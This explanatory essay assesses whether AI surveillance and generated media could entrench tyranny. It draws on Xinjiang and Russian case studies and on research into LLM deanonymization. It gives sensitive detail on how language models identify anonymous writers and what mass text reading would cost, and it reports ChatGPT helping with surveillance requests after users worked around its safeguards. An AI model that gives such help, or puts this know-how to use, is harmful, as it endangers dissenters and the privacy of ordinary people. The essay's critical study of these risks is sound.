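# Could AI surveillance and generated media together sustain a lasting tyranny?

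## The argument and where it comes from

Some researchers, and the head of at least one large AI company, think AI could let a government control its people more completely than any government has before, and keep that control for a very long time, perhaps permanently. The argument rests mainly on two abilities. AI systems can read text, follow speech and recognise faces on a far larger scale than police officers can, which makes possible mass surveillance, the monitoring of a whole population rather than only named suspects. They can also produce text, images, sound and video (generated media), the best of which people struggle to tell from real recordings. A ruler with both abilities would know most of what people say and do, and would decide much of what they see and hear.

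No government has yet used AI surveillance and generated media together to sustain a lasting tyranny. The claim that one could is a forecast, which its proponents base on several smaller claims. A reader can accept some of them and reject others.

### The argument in six steps

1. AI removes the labour limit on watching people. A secret police force can record far more than its officers have time to listen to, so it has to choose its targets. Software that transcribes, translates and summarises conversations makes the choosing unnecessary.
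2. Watching stops opposition before it organises. A strike, an uprising or a coup begins with a few people who find out that they agree. A state that notices those first contacts can break them up, and people who expect it to notice may never make contact at all.
3. Generated media destroys shared evidence and shapes belief. Once a deepfake (generated media that shows a real person or event falsely) looks as good as a genuine recording, a video of soldiers shooting into a crowd no longer proves that they did. The same tools let a government address each citizen in whatever terms that citizen finds persuasive.
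4. Surveillance and generated media strengthen each other. Records of what people fear and trust make propaganda easier to aim, and later records reveal whether it worked. People who cannot agree on what happened are also harder to organise, which leaves the police with less to do.
5. Rulers need fewer willing helpers. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, and clerks leak documents. Machines that do the work of soldiers, censors and informers take away those chances to refuse.
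6. The forces that ended past tyrannies stop working. Foreign armies, revolts and the deaths of leaders have all brought such regimes down or softened them, and AI might help a ruler against each.

People who make this argument differ in how much they claim, and therefore in how many of its steps they need.

The most modest version of the argument is that AI makes repression worse. Cheap surveillance (step 1) is nearly enough to support this version, which doesn't depend on the claims about deepfakes or the deaths of dictators. A police force that can examine more people can punish more of them, even if it often picks the wrong ones and opposition still forms.

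A stronger version is that AI makes autocracies last longer. For that to be true, surveillance (step 2) or generated media (step 3) has to prevent some of the opposition that would otherwise have brought governments down. At least one of the forces that end such governments also has to weaken, which is a partial form of step 6. Replacing unreliable soldiers with machines (step 5) would help, but this version could hold without it.

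The strongest version of the argument is that AI could make an autocracy permanent. That claim fails if even one way of ending the regime remains. A single successful conspiracy or army mutiny would be enough, so steps 1, 2 and 5 have to hold almost without exception, and step 6 has to keep holding for every kind of ending at once. Step 3 is needed if the ruler wants people to believe as well as obey, since a ruler content with sullen obedience might manage with police and drones. The mutual reinforcement in step 4 is essential only if neither technology would be enough by itself.

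### Autocratic, totalitarian, comprehensive, durable

Writers on this subject use a handful of words loosely, and the looseness makes the claim look either stronger or sillier than it is.

An autocracy is a government whose subjects cannot remove its rulers through free and fair elections. China was an autocracy under Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao Zedong's death in 1976. Deng let people return to fairly ordinary lives and moved towards a market economy, but nobody could vote him out. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocratic, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article by Stephen Clare for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

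Totalitarianism is an autocracy that tries to control the whole of its subjects' lives, including what they believe. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, quotes Benito Mussolini's formula for it: "all within the state, nothing outside the state, none against the state." The Soviet Union under Stalin is the standard example. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says such regimes kill so many people because they want to remake human behaviour and people do not want to change. Only credible threats of harsh punishment will make them, and the main way to make a threat credible is to carry it out on a massive scale.

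Control is comprehensive when it reaches into every part of life, including work, travel, worship, reading and private conversation. According to Caplan, Nazi Germany tried to control virtually every area of life only in the last years of the Second World War, while the Soviet Union began trying to do so as soon as Lenin took power.

A durable totalitarian regime is one that lasts well beyond the few decades typical of past ones. North Korea comes nearest, where Clare counted 76 years of rule by three generations of the Kim family as of 2024. A permanent regime is one with no foreseeable end, and history has no example of one.

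Comprehensive control seldom lasted in the twentieth century. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. Caplan observes that milder dictatorships, which leave large parts of life alone, have historically lasted quite well. The interesting form of the claim is therefore that AI would let one government keep control that is both comprehensive and lasting.

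### From Orwell's telescreen to the research agendas

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949, already contains most of the six steps. Its telescreen combines surveillance and media in one machine, a two-way television that broadcasts propaganda into the home while watching the viewer. The main character, Winston Smith, falsifies old newspaper articles for a living, a manual form of destroying shared evidence. A forbidden political treatise in the story lists four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest from outside, revolt by the masses, the rise of a discontented middle group, or a loss of its own confidence. The treatise concludes that a ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently.

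The labour limit also appears in the novel. Orwell could imagine a camera in every room but, it seems, not enough police to watch all the screens. The novel's treatise describes constant surveillance of every citizen, or at least of every citizen important enough to be worth watching. The "proles", about 85 per cent of the population, mostly escape attention.

Caplan treated the idea as a problem for social science and asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. He concluded that it was mostly luck, since only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. He argued that succession undid the Soviet and Chinese systems. New leaders were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices the system required, partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. In a blog post for Econlib (2005) summarising the chapter,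 he named the great technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" and the great political danger as movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison. He gave a 5 per cent chance to a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts for a thousand more.

AI hardly figures in that chapter. Caplan worried more about brain scans to detect sceptics inside the ruling party, drugs to make people docile, genetic screening and longer lives for dictators. In a footnote, he reports a suggestion from Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, that a country might use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too fast.

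Ten years later, AI was central to the argument. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, put "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. (The other three were war between great powers, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and competition that slowly forces everyone to give up what they care about.) The ingredients he listed for such totalitarianism were lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital footprints everywhere.

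Dafoe makes two points that Caplan does not. He extends the danger to democracies, because the same tools could shift power from the public to leaders and so make elected governments easier to capture. He also identifies the consent of military officers as a historical check on dictators, which might be removed by autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator. But his document is a list of questions to research, and it includes opposite possibilities, such as AI advisers that inform citizens and help them form coalitions.

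Noahpinion's blog essay *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* links the two technologies in a popular version of the idea, in which digital tools that create order in autocracies create chaos in democracies. This is easily confused with the claim about a ruler using both technologies at home, but it differs because the autocrat gains partly from open societies becoming ungovernable.

Clare's 2024 article directly connected AI to Caplan's problem of succession. For totalitarianism to ruin the long-term future, he reasoned, a regime has to emerge, dominate at least a large part of the world, and entrench itself. Competition from other states, resistance at home, and succession have stood in the way. AI might counter foreign competition by giving one state a decisive military lead, and domestic resistance through surveillance, lie detection and new weapons. His most novel suggestion is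 that AI could also solve the problem of succession. A dictator could give an AI system control of the army and the police and instruct it to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correcting software and many copies of the system could stop those goals from drifting.

Clare also describes a lesser disaster, in which one large country falls under such a regime and its people never escape, while the rest of the world carries on. He put the probability of a worldwide regime of this kind below 1 per cent over roughly the next century.

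### Amodei's case

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The essay describes AI-enabled tyranny as one of five groups of risk. Its argument concerns what Amodei calls "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought at the time that such systems might be as little as one or two years away, though they could take considerably longer.

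Amodei starts by observing that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He argues that a government with powerful AI would not face those limits. He then names four tools.

The first tool is fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones under AI control could defeat a foreign army and could also follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance. Powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the electronic communications there, which a government could use to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who had never said so outright. The third is propaganda, by which Amodei means persuasion by a trusted companion more than forged recordings. An AI agent could get to know a person over years and gradually shape all of their opinions. The fourth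 is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" (after the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman), which would help a ruler get the most out of the other three.

Amodei ranks the actors he fears in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state, which it has already used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.
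2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. Their safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people depend partly on how many people such an operation needs, and AI tools need few.
3. Non-democratic countries that host large datacentres, which they could seize and use, although they cannot build leading models themselves.
4. AI companies, which control datacentres and models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users through their products.

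An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, makes a case about policing that is related to the second item. It argues that AI law enforcement tends to favour authoritarianism, and its examples include the robot dogs that police already use in several American cities.

Amodei also answers objections. He argues that nuclear deterrence might not prevent a takeover through surveillance and propaganda, because there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He adds that a balance between rival powers might not prevent tyranny either, because several AI-armed blocs could each hold down their own population, and ordinary people would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. He recommends ending sales of advanced chips to China, equipping democracies with AI for defence, banning mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, building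 an international taboo against the worst abuses, and watching AI companies closely.

Amodei has a stake in the policies he recommends. His company, Anthropic, sells AI, including to American intelligence and defence agencies. Blocking chips for China would slow some of its competitors, and arming democracies with AI would bring it customers. Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies. The conflict of interest does not make him wrong, and his fourth category implicates his own firm, but his essay is more useful as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

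### Who doubts it, and where

The main critics mostly aim at one link each.

- Prediction and pre-emption (step 2): *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, disputes that AI can deliver preventive control on a large scale, and treats the all-seeing state as partly a bluff.
- The power of watching over organisers (also step 2): Peter Huber, a critic of Orwell whom Caplan cites, held that Orwell had the effect of technology wrong; fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.
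- The joint effect of the two technologies (step 4): the author of the Noahpinion essay does not believe the theory it sets out, and does not fully disbelieve it either.
- The move from surveillance to long life (step 6): Caplan himself thought that better surveillance would root out dissent more easily but was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer, because the real threat sits inside the ruling party.
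- Duration in general (step 6 again): *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, an online essay, objects that the picture of the unshakeable dictatorship comes from a novel, and that real ones have shown little staying power.
- The same step, from an unexpected quarter: in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, an essay of May 1946 that the Orwell Foundation republishes, Orwell wrote that an "everlasting slave empire" would never come about or, if it did, would not endure. He published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* three years later.

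## How AI turns recorded data into knowledge about each person

The claim that AI removes the labour limit on watching people combines several claims, one for each job in surveillance. Someone has to collect the records, work out whom each one concerns, combine those about the same person, read them, and decide who deserves a closer look. Cameras and databases had taken over much of the collecting and filing before modern AI existed. People still did the reading, which is the job that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) have changed most.

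The best-documented system that does all of these jobs is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Without a password, they could see what officials have to enter and what behaviour the app marks as suspicious, but not what the central computers do with the data.

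### Collecting the records

Much of the data collection in Xinjiang is clerical work. Officials visit people at home, question them and fill in forms with details as minor as the colour of their car and their height in centimetres. Checkpoints read identity cards and faces, and some also copy identifying data from people's phones. The platform tracks phones, cards and vehicles, and collects data on electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Human Rights Watch concluded that it gathers data on everyone in the region.

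Governments can wiretap people and collect nearly all of this data without AI. Russia's security service, the FSB, has had its interception system, SORM, since the mid-1990s. According to *AI in an iron grip*, an August 2026 article in The Insider, an independent Russian news site, SORM logs browsing history, records every call and text message, and stores what it intercepts for years. The same article reports more than 600 million cameras in China. But AI gives governments more reason to collect data on this scale, because recordings of people whom nobody suspects yet are worth keeping once software can search them later.

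The record still has gaps. Two people on a walk without their phones leave no record of what they said, and encryption can keep the state from reading messages. Police in Xinjiang treat some of these gaps as evidence, and have detained someone for repeatedly switching off a phone.

### Putting names to faces

Police can do little with footage of a crowd until they know who is in it. Face recognition software measures the faces in the footage and looks for similar measurements in a database of photographs, such as passport pictures. A police officer could compare the faces with photographs by eye, but only for a handful of people.

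There is good evidence that governments use AI analysis of recorded data against protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments and police forces, drawing on procurement notices, audits and press investigations. One of them is Sfera, which Moscow introduced as a convenient way for metro passengers to pay by face. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Some past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest was under way.

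The Insider reports that security services in Belarus have run face recognition over archived footage of the 2020 and 2021 protest marches, and that people have gone to prison years after they marched. Someone who joins a demonstration today therefore has to worry not only about being identified now, but also that software may identify them from the footage a decade later.

Claims about accuracy deserve more suspicion. According to the article, software from the Chinese company Watrix recognises people by their walk, from behind and up to 50 metres away, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but the article gives no test conditions. If the software got one person in ten wrong, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would produce 10,000 wrong names a day. A newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reports that a camera match in Hangzhou led to a fugitive's arrest within 17 minutes.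 That may well be true, but one arrest doesn't show how many false alarms the system produced.

Camera counts also overstate the coverage of AI surveillance. The Russian government wants to join the country's cameras into one national platform run by AI, but by May 2026 only about 7 per cent of the 15 million cameras were connected to AI.

### Linking records to one person

When all of a person's records carry the same identity number, they can be linked by looking it up. Chinese citizens need their national identity card for many public and private services, and the Xinjiang platform files what it collects under the card number. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reports that the authorities have also connected the platform to records of second-hand car sales, and that one county combined its data with results from a compulsory health check. *How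 Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) singled out AI because it can integrate and strengthen other surveillance tools, but in Xinjiang much of the integration relied on an ordinary identity number.

AI matters more when no shared number links a person's records, such as when people write online under a made-up name. An investigator could often identify these writers from details they revealed about their job, town or hobbies, but this took hours, so most were left alone.

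Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove that protection. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, because nobody can check answers about truly anonymous accounts. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI system with web access a description of each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent recall). When it offered a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

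In a larger test, language models tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. They found 45 per cent of the matches at 99 per cent precision. An older statistical method, adapted from one used to identify anonymous Netflix users by their film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

People are much easier to identify when they have written more. The team also took nearly 10,000 film fans on Reddit, a large discussion site, split each person's posts into two sets, and tried to match the sets. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of the people who had mentioned a single film in both sets and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

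These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues point out that someone who links an account to their own CV is not taking much care. They also tested the system on a small set of people who expected privacy, scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published in redacted form. By the researchers' own judgement, the system identified 9 of 33, though those interviews described published research, which makes a person easier to find.

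The researchers argue that precision should fall less than recall when the method is used on real targets. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the database, the method would still find about 9 per cent of those matches, at 90 per cent precision. The evidence for that estimate is thin. To be right nine times in ten under those conditions, the method could wrongly name no more than about one unmatched account in a million, and the test included only 5,000 unmatched accounts, which is too few to measure an error rate that low.

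A government might not face that problem, because it could have known writing from nearly everyone, but it would have to search a much larger pool. With 90 per cent of its matches correct, the method identified 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. The researchers roughly project 27 per cent for 100 million candidates. Running the web-searching version once on 100 million accounts would cost $100 million to $400 million at their prices. A large state could afford that, but it would still leave most of the careful people unidentified.

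### Reading everything

Older censorship software compared messages with lists of banned words, and people learned to get round it. When Chinese censors blocked the word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship, people wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same. The software missed the substitution, and a human moderator had to catch it. A language model can often work out what "river crab" means from the rest of the conversation. It can also translate, summarise, and answer questions such as whether anyone in a group chat is planning to meet.

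In a country of 100 million people who each produce 20,000 tokens a day, AI could save the labour of 12.5 million full-time readers. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text, and 20,000 of them make about 15,000 words, roughly what a fairly talkative person says in a day. The whole country would therefore produce 1.5 trillion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, the output of eight people, so without AI the government would need an eighth of the population reading seven days a week.

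No secret police force has had nearly enough staff to read everyone's records. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and roughly 180,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million. At the same density, a country of 100 million would have about 550,000 staff and 1.1 million informers. Even if all 550,000 staff did nothing but read, they would cover fewer than one person in twenty.

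An AI model could do the reading for the whole country for $200,000 a day at $0.10 per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model. More capable models cost more. The Insider gives prices of $4.40 for a Chinese model and $25 for an American one. It doesn't state the unit, but AI companies normally quote prices per million tokens. They also charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The Insider's figures look like prices for writing, so they probably overstate the cost of surveillance, which is mostly reading.

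| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $200,000 | $73 million | $0.73 |
| $4.40 | $8.8 million | $3.2 billion | $32 |
| $25 | $50 million | $18 billion | $183 |

Chinese internet companies hire people to review content, so their wages can be compared with the cost of AI. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined advertisements for these jobs and found that the most common pay was about $420 to $840 a month. At those wages, 12.5 million readers would cost $63 billion to $126 billion a year. Even the $25 model would cost less than a third of the lower figure.

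A sensible police force would save the $25 model for the most interesting material. It could have the ten-cent model read everything and pass on the top 1 per cent, for about $700,000 a day in total. So the conclusion that reading is now affordable doesn't depend much on which price is right.

The sum leaves out most of what makes surveillance difficult. It assumes that the government already has the 15,000 words, but most of what people say is never recorded. The Stasi used informers to learn about such conversations, which a language model on a server has no access to. Phones and smart speakers might capture them if the government could get into the devices.

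Speech also has to be transcribed before a language model of this kind can read it. Russia's interception system now transcribes phone calls in real time, according to The Insider. Speech in a noisy room or an unusual dialect is harder to transcribe.

A remark on Tuesday may make sense only in light of what happened on Monday, so the model may also need to read earlier records. If it rereads the previous month along with each new day, it has about thirty times as much to read, and the ten-cent model then costs roughly $6 million a day.

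The country in the example produces about 23 million tokens every second, and someone must also own enough chips to process them. Technical experts doubt claims that Russia's internet regulator already uses AI to filter traffic. They say its filtering equipment lacks the computing power to run so much traffic through complex models as it arrives. The regulator can still analyse stored traffic more slowly.

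### Where the reading goes wrong

Sources disagree about how well AI models interpret text. The Insider says that AI has removed China's need for large numbers of human moderators, and that people now only train the systems and decide the hardest cases. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and concluded that software does much of the censoring, but that companies still want reviewers with "political acumen" and a feel for the news. The advertisements are decent evidence, since companies rarely pay for staff they don't need.

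Human reviewers are still needed partly because models misread satire and coded language. Better models should need less help with that, and Ryan and colleagues expect the dependence on people to shrink. Reviewers are also needed because the Communist Party keeps changing what people may say. An event can make a harmless phrase forbidden within a day, and even a model that reads well cannot apply the new rule until someone supplies it. Reviewers already do some of this work, since many of the advertisements ask them to report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct it.

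Poor language coverage is a harder weakness to fix. The Chinese government particularly wants to monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, but most commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the purpose. Companies have little reason to build expensive models for small markets, so the state is paying for them. It is developing tools to analyse opinion in text, audio and video, and is already testing some. Meanwhile, at least one company was advertising for a reviewer who could read both Tibetan and Uyghur.

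Some systems are meant to read people's feelings. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll-call system alerts a psychologist when a prisoner supposedly looks angry. Inferring someone's state of mind from their face is harder than summarising a message, and Sania and colleagues consider changes in expression an arbitrary sign of criminality. Even a wrong inference can do harm, because the prisoner has no way to contest it.

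### Deciding who deserves a closer look

All this reading has to produce a list short enough for people to act on. The ranking seems to be the crudest part of the Xinjiang platform, although Chinese officials advertise the platform as "predictive". The cameras use advanced image recognition, but according to Sania and colleagues, investigations found that simple rules rather than machine-learned prediction determined whom the authorities detained. A rule might be as basic as flagging anyone who receives calls from abroad.

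A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, shows the results of this. Human Rights Watch checked it against other records and with relatives. It lists more than 2,000 people in detention in the years up to late 2018, with a short reason for each. The platform flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Others were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, using file-sharing software, or because they were born after 1980 and officials thought them untrustworthy. About 10 per cent were there for "terrorism" or "extremism", and the list contains no allegation that any of them plotted or committed violence.

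This contradicts the official claim that the system targets criminals "with precision". The platform may still have served the government, because officials had arrest quotas to fill, and a government that is content to detain too many people has little need for an accurate ranking. Finding the few people who are secretly organising is much harder, because nearly everyone a system flags will be harmless.

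This stage again depended on human labour, because every alert required an official to visit someone and fill in a form. One official admitted to Human Rights Watch in 2019 that "nobody is doing this work properly." When the platform lost track of a villager, officials would ask whether he had been working in the fields, wait for him to say yes, and record that all was well. These invented answers then went back into the database. Officials had strong reason to complete the forms anyway, because the app scored their performance and police had orders to follow the platform without question.

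The country of 100 million would have the same trouble. If its models flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have 100,000 people to check. If two officers spent two hours on each person, the checks would take 50,000 officers a day, about a tenth of a Stasi-sized force. More AI could reduce this work, for example by comparing a villager's story with the location of his phone. But as it gets easier to read the records, the models can also produce more suspicions, and someone still has to follow them up.

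Ordinary Chinese courts also use AI to rank people, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Shanghai's "206 System" rates how dangerous a suspect is to society, to advise prosecutors and judges on arrest and sentencing. Two academics with inside access, whom Ryan and colleagues cite, found that decisions on matters such as bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. The defence learned the recommendation but not how the system had reached it.

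### What police have done with language models so far

The Xinjiang platform is older than modern language models. The evidence about newer systems is weaker because much of it comes from people who are trying to sell something or impress a superior.

In 2025, many local police bureaus in China announced that they had added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their systems. One bureau, in Weiyuan County, said its version could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. An official purchasing document from Shanghai specifies software that raises an alarm when a crowd gathers. The announcements show that police want to be seen using AI, and the purchasing document shows what an authority wanted to buy, but neither shows that the software works. After reviewing many such documents, Ryan and colleagues judged that generative AI was still at a relatively early stage in these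 city surveillance networks. Their report appeared in December 2025, and the field changes quickly, so that judgment may be out of date.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a tool for watching Chinese critics abroad. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users wrote sales pitches for an "Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from sites such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for calls to protest over human rights in China, and sent the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread a claim that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

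OpenAI could not confirm any of those claims and did not know whether anyone had used the tool. It saw the code because one user asked ChatGPT to fix it. The model named most often in the code was a small version of Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. OpenAI could ban the programmers from ChatGPT, but it could not switch off a tool that ran on another company's model. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and this small version was far less capable than the best models even then, but someone apparently thought it good enough to sort social media posts.

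Russia has had mixed results. In July 2026, the head of its Investigative Committee said that new software had identified hundreds of suspects from video, though his statement is the only evidence for this. The FSB's most ambitious known attempt to use language models failed. The agency hired Mikord, a company in Kazan, to build a system called "Spider" that would read Russian and foreign media, pick out activists and forecast protests. The Insider reports that the developers could not get Spider to run reliably across an open network and a separate secret one while also connecting it to the language models. The project stopped, and duty officers kept writing their daily summaries with older tools.

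Mikord struggled with engineering, which chatbots can now help with. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026), Hussain reported the results of 110 requests to the public version of ChatGPT, ranging from planning camera networks to profiling individuals. Half used plain language and half used tricks to get round the model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 73 of the requests, including 33 of the 55 in plain language. It sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of what the user had asked for.

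The two-thirds figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would assist with state surveillance, because Hussain chose the requests by trial and error and only one person judged the answers. Much of the information was probably available elsewhere, and the study did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary web search. Hussain thinks that a skilled surveillance engineer would manage without the help, and that a state with little technical capacity might gain most from it. The study did not test whether such a state could turn the answers into a working system.

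## Why predicting who will rebel is hard

A government that can read everyone's messages still has to decide whom to act against. In most places and times, hardly anyone is organising a revolt, so even a very accurate test will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose ten of a region's one million inhabitants are planning a revolt, and the police have a test that flags 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. The test will probably flag all ten plotters. It will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, which makes about 10,000 false positives (harmless people flagged as threats), so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter.

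This happens because the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, is so low. Suppose the police used an equally accurate test to find people who merely dislike the government, and one person in ten did. It would flag about 99,000 people correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so eleven flags in twelve would be right. Finding the few organisers is therefore harder than measuring a town's overall discontent, partly because measuring discontent doesn't require the police to be right about any particular person.

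Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian use the same example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and conclude that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the figure of 99 per cent. A test that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten correct ones, and the police could investigate all twenty people in a week. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a test, because developers need examples of plotters to train it on and this region has only ten.

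### Testing people more than once

The police could give a second test to the 10,010 people who failed the first. If it is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will clear all but about 100 of the harmless people, and about one flag in 11 will be right. A third test, equally accurate and independent of the other two, would leave about one harmless person, so about nine flags in ten would be right. Each failed test multiplies the odds that a person is a plotter by 99, and the three tests together still catch 97 per cent of the plotters.

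This is a strong reply to the base-rate argument, but it works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a harmless person who fails the first is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the second. A student writing a thesis on revolutions, for example, might read about past uprisings, write to exiles and encrypt her messages to protect the people she interviews. Software that analyses her reading would flag her, and so would software that maps her contacts, because her thesis shapes both. If half of the harmless people who fail the first test also fail the second for reasons like this, 5,000 of them remain flagged instead of 100, and only one flag in 500 is right.

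Running more tests on the same records eventually stops helping. If one harmless person in 1,000 has a record that looks just like a plotter's, every test that relies on those records will flag the same 1,000 harmless people in the region, and at best one flagged person in 100 will be a plotter.

Rereading the records more carefully can still correct simple misunderstandings. At $25 per million tokens, a capable model could reread a year of the 10,000 suspects' words for about $1.8 million. It might clear someone a cheaper model had flagged over a joke or a film review. It couldn't clear the student if everything in her record fits both a thesis and a plot. For that, the police need other information, such as from an informer, an interview or a search of her flat.

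A large police state could do much of this. In a country of 100 million people, the first test would flag about a million. If two officers spent two hours on each, 20,000 officers could visit them all in a month, and a Stasi-sized force would have many times that number. But a two-hour visit is unlikely to be 99 per cent accurate, and officers would have to repeat the process as people changed their minds. Low base rates therefore increase the police work needed to find plotters, but don't make finding them impossible.

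### When false alarms cost little

How much false positives matter to a government depends on what it does to the people it flags. If one in 1,000 of them is a plotter, the government gains by acting against them all if stopping one plotter is worth more to it than the cost of acting against 1,000 people. Imprisoning 10,000 people to stop ten plotters is expensive, but barring all 10,000 from buying train tickets for a week costs almost nothing.

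Some governments are willing to spend a lot on keeping order at home. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on this in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Law hopes the spending will become a strain as China's economy slows, and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost.

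False positives also hurt the government by angering citizens. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens learn from these mistakes that "compliance is no guarantee of safety", which removes a reason to comply. A government can probably withstand this more easily when the mistakes fall on a minority, as in Xinjiang, than when they fall on the whole population.

### The calibration dilemma

A system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off above which the police investigate. A lower cut-off catches more real threats but also more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

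Suppose the police in the region of one million people raise the cut-off until the test flags only one harmless person in 10,000. False alarms fall from 10,000 to 100, but the test might now miss five of the ten plotters. A better test would miss fewer plotters for the same number of false alarms. It would still need a cut-off, so the police would still have to trade missed plotters against false alarms, however much AI improves. But few dictators would mind having to choose between missing one plotter and bothering five harmless people.

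Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to handle the dilemma badly, by tightening control until people are furious and then suddenly loosening it. They call this "threshold whiplash". Their main evidence comes from China during the pandemic.

The Health Code system gave people a green, yellow or red status according to their supposed risk of infection. A change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. The system put some people into quarantine by mistake, with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan Province, depositors wanted to travel there to protest about their money, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red.

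That October, banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing denounced the surveillance state and the "dictator". In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns in what became known as the White Paper protests. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the authorities no forbidden words to punish. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest loosening of Covid rules since the pandemic began. The authorities then detained or pressured some of the protesters.

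These cases are weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma than they first appear. The Health Code was supposed to estimate who might be carrying a virus, so we can learn little from its mistakes about how well software can pick out rebels. The officials in Henan already knew whose travel they wanted to stop, so they didn't need to predict anything. They misused a tool that worked, but depositors still protested that July, and the protest ended in violence.

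The White Paper protests seem to reflect mostly a failure of policy. The lockdowns had made life harder for so many people that an accurate list of everyone angry enough to protest would have been far too long to use. No cut-off would have solved that problem, but ending the lockdowns removed the main cause of the anger. The protests may not have been decisive in ending them, since the policy was also putting growing strain on the economy and the administration.

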